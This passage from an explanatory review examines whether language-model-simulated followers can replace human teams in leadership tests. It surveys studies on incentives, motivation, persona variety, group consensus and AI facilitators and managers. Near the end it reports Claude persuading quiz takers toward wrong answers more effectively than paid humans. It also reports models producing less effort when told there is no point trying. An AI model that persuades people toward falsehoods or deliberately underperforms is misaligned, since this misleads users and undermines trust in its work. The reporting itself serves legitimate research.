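The researchers first gave the program traits such as terseness and scepticism, which might have built their own expectations into the result. When they repeated the search from purely cooperative traits (polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient), the program still arrived at a similar range of behaviour, including friction, so the resistance came largely from the recordings. In a blind test on retail conversations, judges took the resulting customers for human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the usual simulated customers.

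Evidence that training on these personas helps agents serve real people is weaker. In 239 live chats with 36 participants, an agent trained partly on the new personas completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for an agent trained only on ordinary simulated customers. Chance could explain this difference, according to a rough calculation that treats the chats as independent. With the new personas, the score for how closely simulated customers' reactions to errors resembled people's rose from 23 to 76 out of 100 in retail tasks, but it hardly changed when the test included airline tasks.

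A simulation fitted to recordings can match how often people push back without matching what makes them do so or what wins them over. Suppose human followers object in 20% of their messages, mostly after a leader ignores a question. Simulated followers that object in a random 20% of messages would match that rate, but they would object just as often to a leader who answers questions as to one who ignores them.

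For a leadership test, the recordings would have to show many leaders asking teams to accept something unwelcome. Transcripts from the 249-leader experiment wouldn't be enough, because those followers had nothing to resist. Researchers could fit the simulated followers to the conversations of half the leaders, then check whether the other leaders met the same resistance from simulated teams as from human ones and overcame it in the same ways.

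## Whether simulated followers can be motivated

A leader who has overcome a team's objections still needs its members to work hard. People choose how much care and energy to put into a job, and they can do the minimum without refusing anything. The experiment with 249 leaders didn't test this, but positive emotion in a leader's messages was less strongly correlated with success in simulated teams than in human ones.

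### What a better speech did for human workers

In *Just Words?*, Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2021) measured how much a leader's speech can change people's output. They hired temporary workers to stuff envelopes for the Christmas fundraising campaign of a children's hospital in Birmingham, England. The workers, who didn't know they were in a study, came to an agency's office in small groups for instructions and a five-minute speech about the importance of the job. They then took home enough material for 350 envelopes and brought back the finished ones the next day.

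Everyone received £28.40. Groups were randomly assigned to hear a standard speech, a charismatic speech, or the standard speech with the chance to earn a 12p bonus for each envelope beyond the first 220.

| Condition | Average envelopes per worker | Pay per envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speech | 231 | 12.3p |
| Charismatic speech | 271 | 10.5p |
| Standard speech and bonus | 278 | 13.4p |

The charismatic speech raised output by 17% over the standard speech, nearly as much as the 20% from the bonus, and spot checks found no loss of quality. The same actor gave both speeches, and their content was similar. The charismatic one contained 44 rhetorical techniques, such as metaphors, stories and contrasts, in 48 sentences, compared with 16 in 41 sentences. The actor also used about six times as many expressive gestures and facial expressions. The standard speech was already decent, so the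 17% does not measure the effect of giving a speech compared with giving none.

Only 106 workers took part, in 15 sessions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The published significance test implies a margin of error from about 2 to 79 extra envelopes. It is also unclear why the speech worked. When Antonakis and colleagues showed recordings to people online, the charismatic version didn't make the job seem more meaningful or stir different emotions.

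In three laboratory experiments, people watched a charismatic or a plainer speech on video and then played a public goods game in groups of four, in which each player decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. When the group watched together, contributions were about 19% higher after the charismatic speech. When people watched alone, the difference was smaller and statistically weaker. A faithful simulated team should therefore work harder after a charismatic speech, and the speech should have less effect on followers who each receive it alone.

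### Why the work has to cost something

Antonakis and colleagues describe a worker's choice with a simple model:

satisfaction = pay + inner reward − cost of effort

The inner reward is the satisfaction of helping a good cause, or relief from guilt about not helping. The burden of effort includes boredom, tiredness and lost free time, and it grows with each extra envelope. Workers stop when the next envelope would add more burden than reward. A charismatic leader increases the inner reward from each envelope, so workers stop later.

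Suppose a worker gets an inner reward of 23 points for each envelope stuffed. The first envelope takes 0.1 points of effort, the second 0.2, and so on. The 230th takes 23 points, so the worker stops there. If a better speech raises the reward to 27 points, the worker stops at 270. But if stuffing envelopes takes no effort, the worker finishes all 350 after either speech, so the output can't be used to judge the leader.

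A language model given a task has no free time to protect, and its developers have trained it to help whoever asks. If simulated followers work as hard as they can for every leader, an inspiring leader will score no better than a dull one.

### Promising a model money

To measure how hard people work, economists use real-effort tasks, which are short, tedious exercises whose results depend on attention. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (*Artificial Effort*, 2026) gave eight such tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included adding three numbers, counting the zeros in a grid of 150 digits, solving small sudokus and copying strings of symbols. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether participants in online experiments could hand these tasks to a chatbot, but also tested whether the models responded to incentives.

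Each model tried each task 20 times under each of five prompts. The models answered 68.5% of questions correctly under the prompt that mentioned neither money nor people. The other four prompts either ruled out payment or promised $0.50 per correct answer, with or without a sentence telling the model it was a human participant in a research experiment.

| Correct answers | No payment | $0.50 per correct answer |
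|---|---|---|
| No persona | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Told that it is a human participant | 68.6% | 68.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Each percentage comes from 3,680 answers, so an average effect of more than about three percentage points would probably have shown up. Easy tasks can't explain the result either. Under the neutral prompt, the models solved every addition problem but only 25% of the sudokus, and they counted the zeros correctly only 27% of the time.

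A model can change how much computation it does by writing a longer or shorter answer, and many recent models can also reason for longer before answering. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that models have no "effort margin" because each request sets off a fixed computation regardless of any promises in the prompt. Their experiment gave models little chance to vary their computation. They set adjustable reasoning to "high", marked any response over 2,048 tokens (word fragments) as wrong, and compared only accuracy across the prompts.

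All five prompts also told the model to be as accurate as possible. A model that follows instructions will try to do so with or without pay, while a person given the same instruction may still make little effort. The experiment is good evidence that promising money doesn't make models more accurate on short tasks with strict instructions, but weaker evidence about a longer assignment in which the follower decides how much to do.

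The result for the human persona is more troubling for leadership tests. Pay often makes people work harder, as it did in Birmingham, but it didn't have that effect on a model that was told it was human. A researcher who writes "you are an employee" in a prompt therefore can't assume that the model will respond to a bonus as an employee would.

### Asking models how motivated they are

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation for about 1,300 tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. The models tended to give explaining computer code a high rating and counting to a billion a low one. The ratings were stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between a model's first and second answers.

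The ratings were also related to what the models did. In separate conversations, models choosing between two tasks tended to pick the one they had rated higher. The quality of their work, as judged by another language model, correlated with ratings given before the task (0.33) and afterwards (0.41).

These correlations don't show that motivation improved the work. The type of task accounts for 68% of the variation in ratings, and some tasks required things a chatbot can't or won't do, such as physical actions. A model may rate coding highly and do it well because coding suits chatbots.

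The ratings may also reflect what people write about motivation. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical human, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the answers about humans and 0.39 with those about AI. The models' ratings were high even for volunteering at an animal shelter, which people expected to appeal to humans but not to AI.

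A second experiment provides better evidence because the researchers changed the motivation themselves, by putting one of ten short messages before each task. One message promised a $1,000 reward, and another warned that the task was probably too difficult and that there was "no point in trying hard". Encouraging messages and threats raised the models' reported motivation, and discouraging messages lowered it by more.

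### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies mostly measured different things. Belotti and colleagues counted correct answers to short questions. Nahum and colleagues looked at reported motivation, choices between tasks, and the length and apparent quality of answers, many of them open-ended.

| What the researchers measured | Promises, encouragement or threats | Discouragement |
|---|---|---|
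| Correct answers (Belotti and colleagues) | No detectable change from promised pay | Not tested |
| Reported motivation (Nahum and colleagues) | Rose | Fell |
| Choice of task (Nahum and colleagues) | More likely to choose the task | Much less likely |
| Effort and quality, as judged by a model (Nahum and colleagues) | Mixed | Fell |

Neither Nahum and colleagues nor Belotti and colleagues found that promising a reward reliably improves a model's work. In four of the five models Nahum and colleagues tested, threatening a loss of money was more effective than promising a gain. The threats also led to longer answers. Belotti and colleagues didn't test threats.

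The main disagreement is about whether a model's effort can change at all. Nahum and colleagues have the better case that it can, since discouraged models wrote shorter and worse answers. But these models may have been following an instruction rather than losing motivation, because telling a model that there is no point in trying hard is close to telling it not to try. Models given an agreeable persona similarly seem to treat it as an order to agree.

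If simulated followers respond in the same way, a leader who calls the work pointless will get less out of them, but an inspiring leader may get no more than an ordinary one. The test would then identify leaders who discourage their teams but fail to distinguish good leaders from average ones.

A questionnaire could hide this problem. If simulated followers rated their own motivation, the inspiring leader would probably score well, because encouragement raised the models' ratings even when it didn't improve their work. The Birmingham experiment counted envelopes instead of relying on such answers. A leadership test should likewise measure what the followers produce.

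### When the scenario already contains the effect

A simulation can also appear to show motivation because its designers wrote the effect into the instructions. *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that turns a written description into a simulation and comes with 50 ready-made scenarios. One recreates the Hawthorne experiments, run at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s, which became famous for suggesting that workers produce more when someone pays attention to them.

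According to the description given to the simulation, leaders raise productivity "through care and attention", and this attention influences workers' performance. If the simulated workers then produced more for an attentive leader, the model would only be following the description, though the result would look right to anyone who knew the Hawthorne story.

The paper gives no productivity results for this scenario and doesn't compare it with human workers. Of its two realism checks, one is on the spread of culture and the other is on rents in Brazil. The code for the organisational scenarios averaged 4 out of 5 for quality, but that score measures how well the code follows the description, which may be wrong about people.

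In a later study, *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, the same group (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a public goods game to see how a leader's contribution affects what followers give, then ran a parallel experiment with 120 people. The simulated and human results correlated at 0.915 across the versions of the game. The followers had something to lose, since they couldn't keep what they gave to the group. This is encouraging evidence that simulated followers can respond to a leader's example much as people do.

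The correlation doesn't establish effect fidelity, because it would be just as high if the leader's influence were twice as strong in the simulation. Giving coins is also easier to simulate than working harder, because the model only has to name an amount rather than produce better work.

### Scripting fatigue and reasons to shirk

Researchers could add the missing cost themselves. Take a team that has to check a long set of accounts. A program could run each follower's working day as follows:

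1. The follower starts with 100 units of energy, and checking a page uses 5.
2. After every five pages, the cost of a page rises by 1 unit, to represent fatigue.
3. The follower can save energy for a private project that earns points for itself but not for the team. The leader sees the finished pages but not the energy left over.
4. After each message from the leader, the model playing the follower decides how many more pages to check.

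The program running the simulation should track each follower's fatigue and enforce the limits on its work. A persona can't be relied on to produce the effects of fatigue, because a model told that it is tired might complain of exhaustion and still check every page perfectly. In Belotti and colleagues' experiment, each attempt was a separate request, so the models could not tire or improve with practice as people do.

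The fourth step determines what a leader's score means. The designer can decide how followers respond to the leader. In the envelope example, where each envelope brings a reward of 23 points, the designer might add 4 points if the leader explains why the work matters and 1 point if the leader checks on progress. Ana explains the purpose and gets 270 envelopes, while Ben checks on progress and gets 240. A designer who believed more in supervision could swap the two bonuses, and Ben would win. The score would therefore show which leader's style fit the designer's theory, as with scripted resistance.

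Taking the 4 points from the Birmingham experiment wouldn't solve this. The simulated team would reproduce the 17% gain because the designer had built it in. The figure also comes from one actor speaking in person to strangers about a charity, so it is a poor guide to how staff would respond to a manager who sends them typed messages all day.

Scripted fatigue is more useful for testing whether a leader can manage limited effort. Suppose two followers each have 40 units of energy left, but checking a page takes 8 units for the tired one and 5 for the fresh one. The tired follower can then check five more pages and the fresh one eight. A leader who notices the difference and gives the fresh follower more of the work will finish sooner. This advantage doesn't depend on a theory of what inspires people, but researchers would still need human teams to find out whether leaders who do well with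 simulated followers also do well with people.

The other option is to have the model predict how a person would respond. A model can predict that a person would get tired without getting tired itself, so this remains possible despite the finding that pay doesn't improve the model's own accuracy. The leader's score would then depend on the model's predictions about motivation, which researchers can check, for example by giving a model the transcripts of the two Birmingham speeches and asking it to predict how many envelopes each worker would finish.

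Because the model may have read about that experiment, a proper test would need new speeches and new human workers. The speeches should come from many leaders, to show whether the simulation ranks them in the same order as human workers' output does. The test should also vary whether the workers listen alone or together. Testing human workers would be expensive, since halving the margin of error on the Birmingham result would take about four times as many of them.

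## Whether a set of personas varies and interacts like a real team

Even if simulated followers obeyed, objected and worked as people do on average, three of them together might not behave like a human team, because the members of a real team differ from and influence one another.

### Right effects, wrong spread

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 experiments using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The models reproduced roughly three-quarters of the main effects (simple differences between conditions), but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one effect depends on something else. For example, close supervision might help new staff but annoy experienced ones. Much of what a leader needs to know takes this form, so the lower figures are more relevant. The study also excluded every experiment in which people worked in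 groups.

The simulated effects were about two to three times too large. A lack of variety can cause this on its own, because researchers usually measure an effect against the spread of the answers:

standardised effect = difference between the averages ÷ standard deviation of the answers

Suppose a leader's apology raises trust by half a point on a seven-point scale, both in people and in simulated followers. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.25 among people and 0.5 in the simulation, the standardised effects are 0.4 and 1.0 respectively. The average gain is the same, but the simulation makes the apology look far more dependable than it is. When answers hardly vary, even a trivial difference can also be statistically significant, which may be why the models so often produced effects where people had shown none.

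Dividing every simulated effect by 2.5 would not correct the results, because simulations also don't reliably show which effects are large. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu and colleagues found that simulated participants tended either to match the human result on a test closely or to miss it almost completely.

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) used language models to repeat nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models largely reproduced the effects, but their answers had the wrong spread and matched people's answers poorly at the extremes. They also missed cases in which people split into separate camps. If half a team wants to finish early and the other half wants to check everything twice, simulating the average member produces a team of moderates, without the two camps a real leader would have to deal with.

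The same problem appears when models work as a team. In the beer game, a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and manufacturer order stock from one another, with delays, and small changes in demand tend to grow along the chain. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had models play all four roles and compared their orders with those of people at two American universities. The table shows how much the orders fluctuated when players could not see each other's stock.

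| Players | Median order variance | Average order variance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 14 | 31 |
| People, first university | 20 | 8,434 |
| People, second university | 31 | 1,148 |

The medians are similar, so the typical simulated player imitates the typical person fairly well. The averages differ greatly because a few people's orders swung widely. Some of them may have misunderstood the game or mistyped a number, but real teams contain such people too. A leader who catches a disastrous order gains a great deal in a human team, but a simulated team offers no such gain. The models with stronger reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, were even steadier, so better models may make this problem worse.

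### Stereotypes in place of people

Simulated followers can also vary around the wrong average. *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?* (Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos, 2026) compared a survey of 420 technology workers in Silicon Valley with answers from five models, each simulating 420 respondents. Of the real workers, 74% said they would build a feature that restricts people's freedom if their company pressured them to, compared with about 30% of the simulated workers. The researchers suggest that the models may have drawn on technology companies' public statements about ethics.

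This error grows for a whole team. If three workers decide independently, all three would go along with the order 41% of the time at the human rate (0.74³) and 3% of the time at the simulated rate (0.30³). If the simulated workers always made the same choice, all three would comply 30% of the time. That is closer to the human figure, but only because making the workers too alike partly offsets their low compliance rate. The survey asked people what they would do, and their actual behaviour might differ.

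The simulated workers also matched the stereotype that political moderates are the most reasonable, but in the real survey, centrists were the least concerned about ethical problems. The five models' answers were more like each other than like the real workers' answers, so agreement between models is poor evidence that a simulation is accurate.

Stereotypes can affect how followers treat a leader. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) had 748 people, in groups of four that each included two men, elect a leader for an exercise about survival at sea. When names and genders were visible, groups elected a man 64% of the time, although men did no better on the task. The researchers then gave each participant's profile to small models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and asked them to vote.

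Groups simulated with Google's Gemini often elected the same person as the human group and reproduced its bias. Groups simulated with Anthropic's Claude usually elected the most able candidate and matched the human choices less often. Gemini would better forecast how a woman would fare with a biased team, but an employer looking for the most able leader may prefer simulated followers without the bias. When the researchers removed the demographic details, the simulated groups no longer matched the human choices at all. Bias may matter less once a leader is in place, since gender was not associated with success in either human or simulated teams in the experiment with 249 leaders.

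Simulations in general have difficulty with sensitive subjects such as race. In the replication by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 reproduced 76.8% of main effects in studies that didn't involve race and 41.5% in studies that did. This may be because it was trained to avoid offensive answers.

The evidence is weakest for people outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. All 12 studies in *HumanStudy-Bench* had WEIRD participants, so a model could do well on them and still be wrong about a team in Lagos or Jakarta. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) describes a broader comparison by Hu and colleagues, covering more than 130 countries, in which the best model scored about 41 out of 100. About three-quarters of the leaders in the 249-leader experiment had been to university, and its simulated followers had no personas, so it provides no evidence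 that a persona of a factory worker with little schooling behaves like a real one.

### How groups of models share information

In the election experiment, the models read transcripts of the human discussions instead of talking to each other. Qian and colleagues had tried using model-written discussions, but these went in directions the human ones never did. Studies of puzzles show more precisely how model and human conversations differ.

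The evacuation puzzle, in which four people each hold one private clue, comes from HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks that Li and colleagues used to test 15 models. Groups made up of one model averaged 30.1% after discussion, while a single copy with all the facts averaged 80.7%. On the three tasks that both people and GPT-4.1 attempted, the results were:

| Correct answers | People | GPT-4.1 |
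|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at solving the puzzle but gained less from discussing it. Discussion closed 31% of the gap between the first and last rows for GPT-4.1, compared with 54% for people. Some models did much better (Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1% across the 65 tasks), but models that reasoned well individually didn't reliably reason well in a group. The models are all from 2025 or earlier, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

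The groups failed mainly because members didn't mention their private clues. When a program made every member list all its facts in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Instructing the members to share everything was less effective, raising accuracy on the three tasks in the table from 23.3% to 46.7%.

A leader can make up for what these groups lack by asking members for their clues. If simulated followers withhold clues until someone asks and then report everything, a leader can do most of the job with one good opening message. The test would then measure little besides whether leaders know to ask.

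Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three models but by only 1 point in groups of seven, although the tasks also differed. A simulated test that works with three followers may therefore not work for a department.

Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, compared 500 human group chats with chats between three models. The groups worked on versions of the Wason task, in which they see four cards and decide which to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". In both the human and model groups, discussion often improved the average member's answer but less often led to a better answer than the best member's starting one.

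The human and model groups reached these similar results through different conversations. Human chats averaged 28 turns, while the average for model groups ranged from 5 to 13. The models followed the majority more and settled on an answer sooner. If only one member had initially chosen a card, people nearly always brought it up early, while the models often never mentioned it.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) shows that simulated teams can agree too often even when their members start with varied opinions. Shao recreated 100 of the human groups and gave each simulated member the answer a real participant had given before the discussion, so the simulated teams began with the same disagreements as the human ones. Because about a fifth of the people never posted a message, the fairest comparison uses the 45 groups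 in which everyone posted. Of these human groups, 51% ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated versions in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode.

The members seem to have reached agreement differently in the two modes. When Shao hid the members' messages from each other, agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so those members had mostly been going along with one another. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, because separate copies of the model tended to reach the same answer independently. Stopping followers from talking to each other, as the 249-leader experiment did, prevents them from going along with one another but doesn't prevent copies of the same model from reaching the same answer independently.

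Agreement was also a poor sign of a correct answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99% of the groups in reasoning mode still agreed, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. In Asch-style tests, models rarely joined a majority that was obviously wrong. On a hard question, a simulated team may need a leader to challenge its consensus more often than a human team does, but it will give the leader much less practice at drawing out silent members, because its members almost always spoke.

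### How a more uniform test can look better

Uniform followers can make a leadership test look more accurate while it measures less of what matters. The calculation below uses invented figures. Suppose leaders account for 0.4 of the variance in the scores of human teams, and differences between teams, including luck, account for the other 0.6. If each leader has six teams, the reliability of a leader's average score is:

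0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/6) = 0.80

Near-identical followers remove many of the differences between teams. If this halves the 0.6 to 0.3, reliability rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3/6), or 0.89. The scores become more consistent, but the test is no more valid, because it still measures the same skill.

It may well measure less. Suppose that 0.15 of the 0.4 comes from adapting to different people, such as giving a confused follower more time. If all the followers are alike, leaders have no chance to show this skill, and only 0.25 is left. Assuming that adapting is unrelated to the leaders' other skills, the highest possible correlation with the human test is:

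√(0.25 ÷ 0.40) = 0.79

That limit applies no matter how many simulated teams each leader has, and even if the human test has no measurement error. The table compares three tests, each with six teams per leader. Its last column shows how well the scores match leaders' true ability to lead people.

| Test | Variance from leaders | Variance from teams and luck | Reliability | Correlation with true ability |
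|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Simulated teams, near-identical followers | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Simulated teams, random variation added | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The test with near-identical followers is more reliable than the human test but considerably worse at identifying good leaders, so comparing the two on reliability alone would lead to choosing the wrong test.

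Variety among simulated followers is useful only when leaders can respond to it. If a program makes followers forget clues at random, and nothing the leader does can help, the test gets worse because the leader's score depends more on luck. But if a follower misreads a clue and corrects the mistake when asked to look again, a careful leader would score better than a careless one.

The limit in this example is close to the corrected correlation of 0.81 that Weidmann and colleagues found. Their figure may have fallen short of 1 because the test with simulated followers doesn't measure skill at adapting to different people, but other differences between people and GPT-4o could also explain it. Researchers could test this by giving simulated followers different habits and seeing whether the correlation with the human test rises.

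### Attempts to restore variety

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested whether richer personas produce more varied opinions by asking seven models 100 open-ended questions, using 20 personas at several levels of detail. A single sentence giving an occupation produced most of the gain in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't consistently help, and it reduced variety in some models. A 150-word life story brought a modest further gain. Yao didn't compare the opinions with people's, so the results don't show whether the more varied opinions were also more realistic.

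Other studies also found little benefit from extra detail. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, adding demographic details brought nine of ten models closer to the human results, but also adding a life story had no consistent effect. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that personas became more alike as they gained attributes. Differences between the simulated groups correlated weakly or negatively with differences between the real ones. Extra detail can also have too strong an effect, as when one sentence about agreeableness changed how much a model conformed.

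Using data from real individuals should help more, since each persona's details then come from the same person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They then asked these "digital twins" and the real people the same new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so 1 is perfect.

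| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers without a model | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Demographic facts and all other answers | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because random answers already score 0.63 and a model can do well by giving everyone a typical answer. The correlation is more informative for a team because it shows whether the twin of a trusting person is more trusting than the twin of a suspicious one. The correlation is only 0.20, so the twins barely preserve such differences, and under statistical calibration they would add at most about 4% to the value of a human sample. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* also reports that the twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

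An earlier study built twins from two-hour interviews and reported much higher correlations. Peng and colleagues point out that it calculated them across questions for each person, so a twin can score well by giving popular answers. Interviews may still be better source material than questionnaires, but comparing these correlations can't show whether they are.

Researchers can also ask a model to simulate a whole group in one request. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) tested this on where people first click on a website, and in 96% of tasks the single request matched the real clicks better than simulating participants one by one. For a leadership test, a model could perhaps design three contrasting followers together before playing them separately, though the study didn't test conversations.

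Changing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, such as temperature, has had mixed results. Yao found that a higher temperature made almost no difference to the variety of opinions, and Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Zhang and colleagues, however, brought the spread of business decisions closer to people's by adjusting temperature and related settings. They identified the best settings by comparing the output with human answers, so a researcher would need human answers for each new task. Asking the models to reason step by step helped in some experiments and worsened the results in others.

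Assigning one member to disagree can prevent a group from settling on an answer too early, but the effect depends on the model. In HiddenBench, adding one dissenter to a group of four raised accuracy from 23% to 49% with GPT-4.1 but cut it from 89% to 31% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A researcher who added such a follower could make the leader's job easier or harder without knowing which.

The remaining option is to build a team from different models. Tak and colleagues found that mixed groups started with more varied answers than single-model groups and usually improved more through discussion. However, 30% to 41% of mixed groups ended up below their best member's starting score, depending on which model was in the majority, compared with 22% to 28% of single-model groups. This made mixed groups more like human groups on this measure, since 48% of human groups also ended up below their best member's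 starting score.

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, drawing each answer from one of ten models at random matched the human results less well than using a typical single model. Models differ because companies trained them differently, and there is little reason to expect these differences to resemble those between a nervous new recruit and a colleague who has done the job for twenty years.

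## Whether results carry over when the leader is an AI

The 249 leaders in the experiment were all human, so the correlation between its two tests doesn't show that a language model that leads simulated followers well would also lead people well. The model may do better with simulated followers because they run on the same model and share its habits, or because it was trained with simulated people and learned what works on them. People may also behave differently when they know that an AI is in charge.

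### AI facilitators in human groups

Two large experiments put an AI facilitator into human groups working on hidden-profile tasks, and they reached different results.

Alsobay and colleagues recruited 1,475 people for 281 groups, which had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, while others had a one-off reminder to share information, a human facilitator or GPT-4o. The model posted every 90 seconds, and about two-thirds of its messages addressed a member directly. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned, on average, 2.9 more of the 30 facts than unaided groups. Every member contributed something new in 61% of groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of unaided groups. But only 23% of groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31% of unaided groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

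In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 414 people in 138 groups of three chose between candidates for a university post. GPT-5 helped two-thirds of the groups, either in the group chat or through private messages to each member. Of the 46 unaided groups, 15 chose correctly (32.6%), compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) in each of the two GPT-5 conditions.

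The experiments differed in many ways:

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Group size | Five | Three |
| What members' own facts suggested | The same wrong city for everyone | A different candidate for each member |
| When the model wrote | Every 90 seconds, or when addressed | When it judged that a message would help |
| Response to early agreement | No specific instruction | Argued for another option |
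| Pay | Flat fee | Bonus for a unanimous correct choice |
| Counted as correct | Majority chose correctly | All three chose correctly |

The members' starting preferences probably mattered a lot. In every hiring group, the three members each leaned towards a different one of the three candidates, so one of them started with facts that favoured the right answer, whereas nobody in the city task did.

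The scoring rule may also have contributed to the improvement, because a hiring group failed if even one of its three members voted for the wrong candidate. Groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may have come from persuading a last dissenter. Sharing more information can't fully explain the improvement, because groups whose members received private messages improved just as much without sharing significantly more private facts about the best candidate.

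GPT-5 also intervened more selectively. After each new message, it rated from 0 to 100 how useful a summary, a prompt to a quiet member or a counterargument would be, and wrote one only if the highest score was above 70. GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for human facilitators, and some participants found them disruptive. But so much else changed between the experiments that the results can't show how much the newer model or the better timing helped.

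Facilitating also involves much less than leading. Neither facilitator had any authority over its groups, and neither started with the facts about the options. Alsobay and colleagues kept GPT-4o from recommending a city. They also scored the cities for each group, adding a point for every favourable fact the group had shared and subtracting one for every unfavourable fact. By this score, the best city would have won in 63% of the groups with GPT-4o and 60% of the unaided groups.

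Most groups that failed had therefore shared enough information to choose correctly. An AI leader with the authority to decide could have added up the points and been right almost three times as often as the groups GPT-4o facilitated. The experiment may greatly understate what the same model could have achieved in charge, at least when a team only has to supply facts.

### Persuading and managing people

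A leader often has to convince people, and some AI models could already do this better than paid human persuaders in 2025. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, tried to talk them into particular answers. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders for persuading them. Nobody told the quiz takers whether their persuader was a human or an AI.

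| Answer the persuader argued for | Followed a human | Followed Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Wrong | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Overall | 59.9% | 67.5% |

These percentages include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so the differences between the columns are more informative than the percentages themselves. Claude's advantage was largest when it argued for a wrong answer, but it became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. A leader has to keep a team's trust for much longer than ten questions. If a simulated team lost trust after bad advice more slowly than people do, the test would favour a leader who bluffs.

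Evidence on AI managers is thinner, and people's opinions of them don't match how people behave under them. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on employment, describes an experiment by Dong and colleagues in which online workers had either an AI or a human manager. Performance, motivation and sense of fairness did not differ significantly between the two groups. Yet in a survey from the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. Other studies in the review found that people feel they have lower status under an algorithm, and that they rate the same supportive message as less empathetic when it is labelled as coming from AI.

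A language model's training text contains many opinions about AI bosses but few records of people working for one. A simulated follower whose prompt mentions an AI manager might therefore respond with the hostility that people express in surveys but don't show at work.

Telling people that an AI will judge their work can also change how they do it. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for pictures and told them that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade the results. People with the AI grader wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, but spent less time on them. Their captions were also worse than others of the same length, and they were nearly twice as likely to use outside tools. The AI in this study was only a grader, but grading is part of a manager's job. An AI leader that measured only the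 amount of output would have recorded an improvement and missed the decline in quality.

An AI manager's decisions also affect how people see it. In Cui and Yasseri (2025), *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, 556 people worked in teams of three under a manager labelled as human or AI. The manager supposedly gave a bonus to the best player, but the software chose the winner at random. People who missed out generally rated the manager as less fair than before, and the drop was steepest when the manager was labelled as a female AI. No one managed the teams, so the experiment measures reactions to a label and an outcome rather than to leadership.

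Workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) said that when AI systems assigned their work, people tended to presume the system was right, found that deviating had drawbacks, and had fewer chances to ask questions or negotiate exceptions. If that is common, an AI leader may meet less open resistance than a human one, whatever people think of it.

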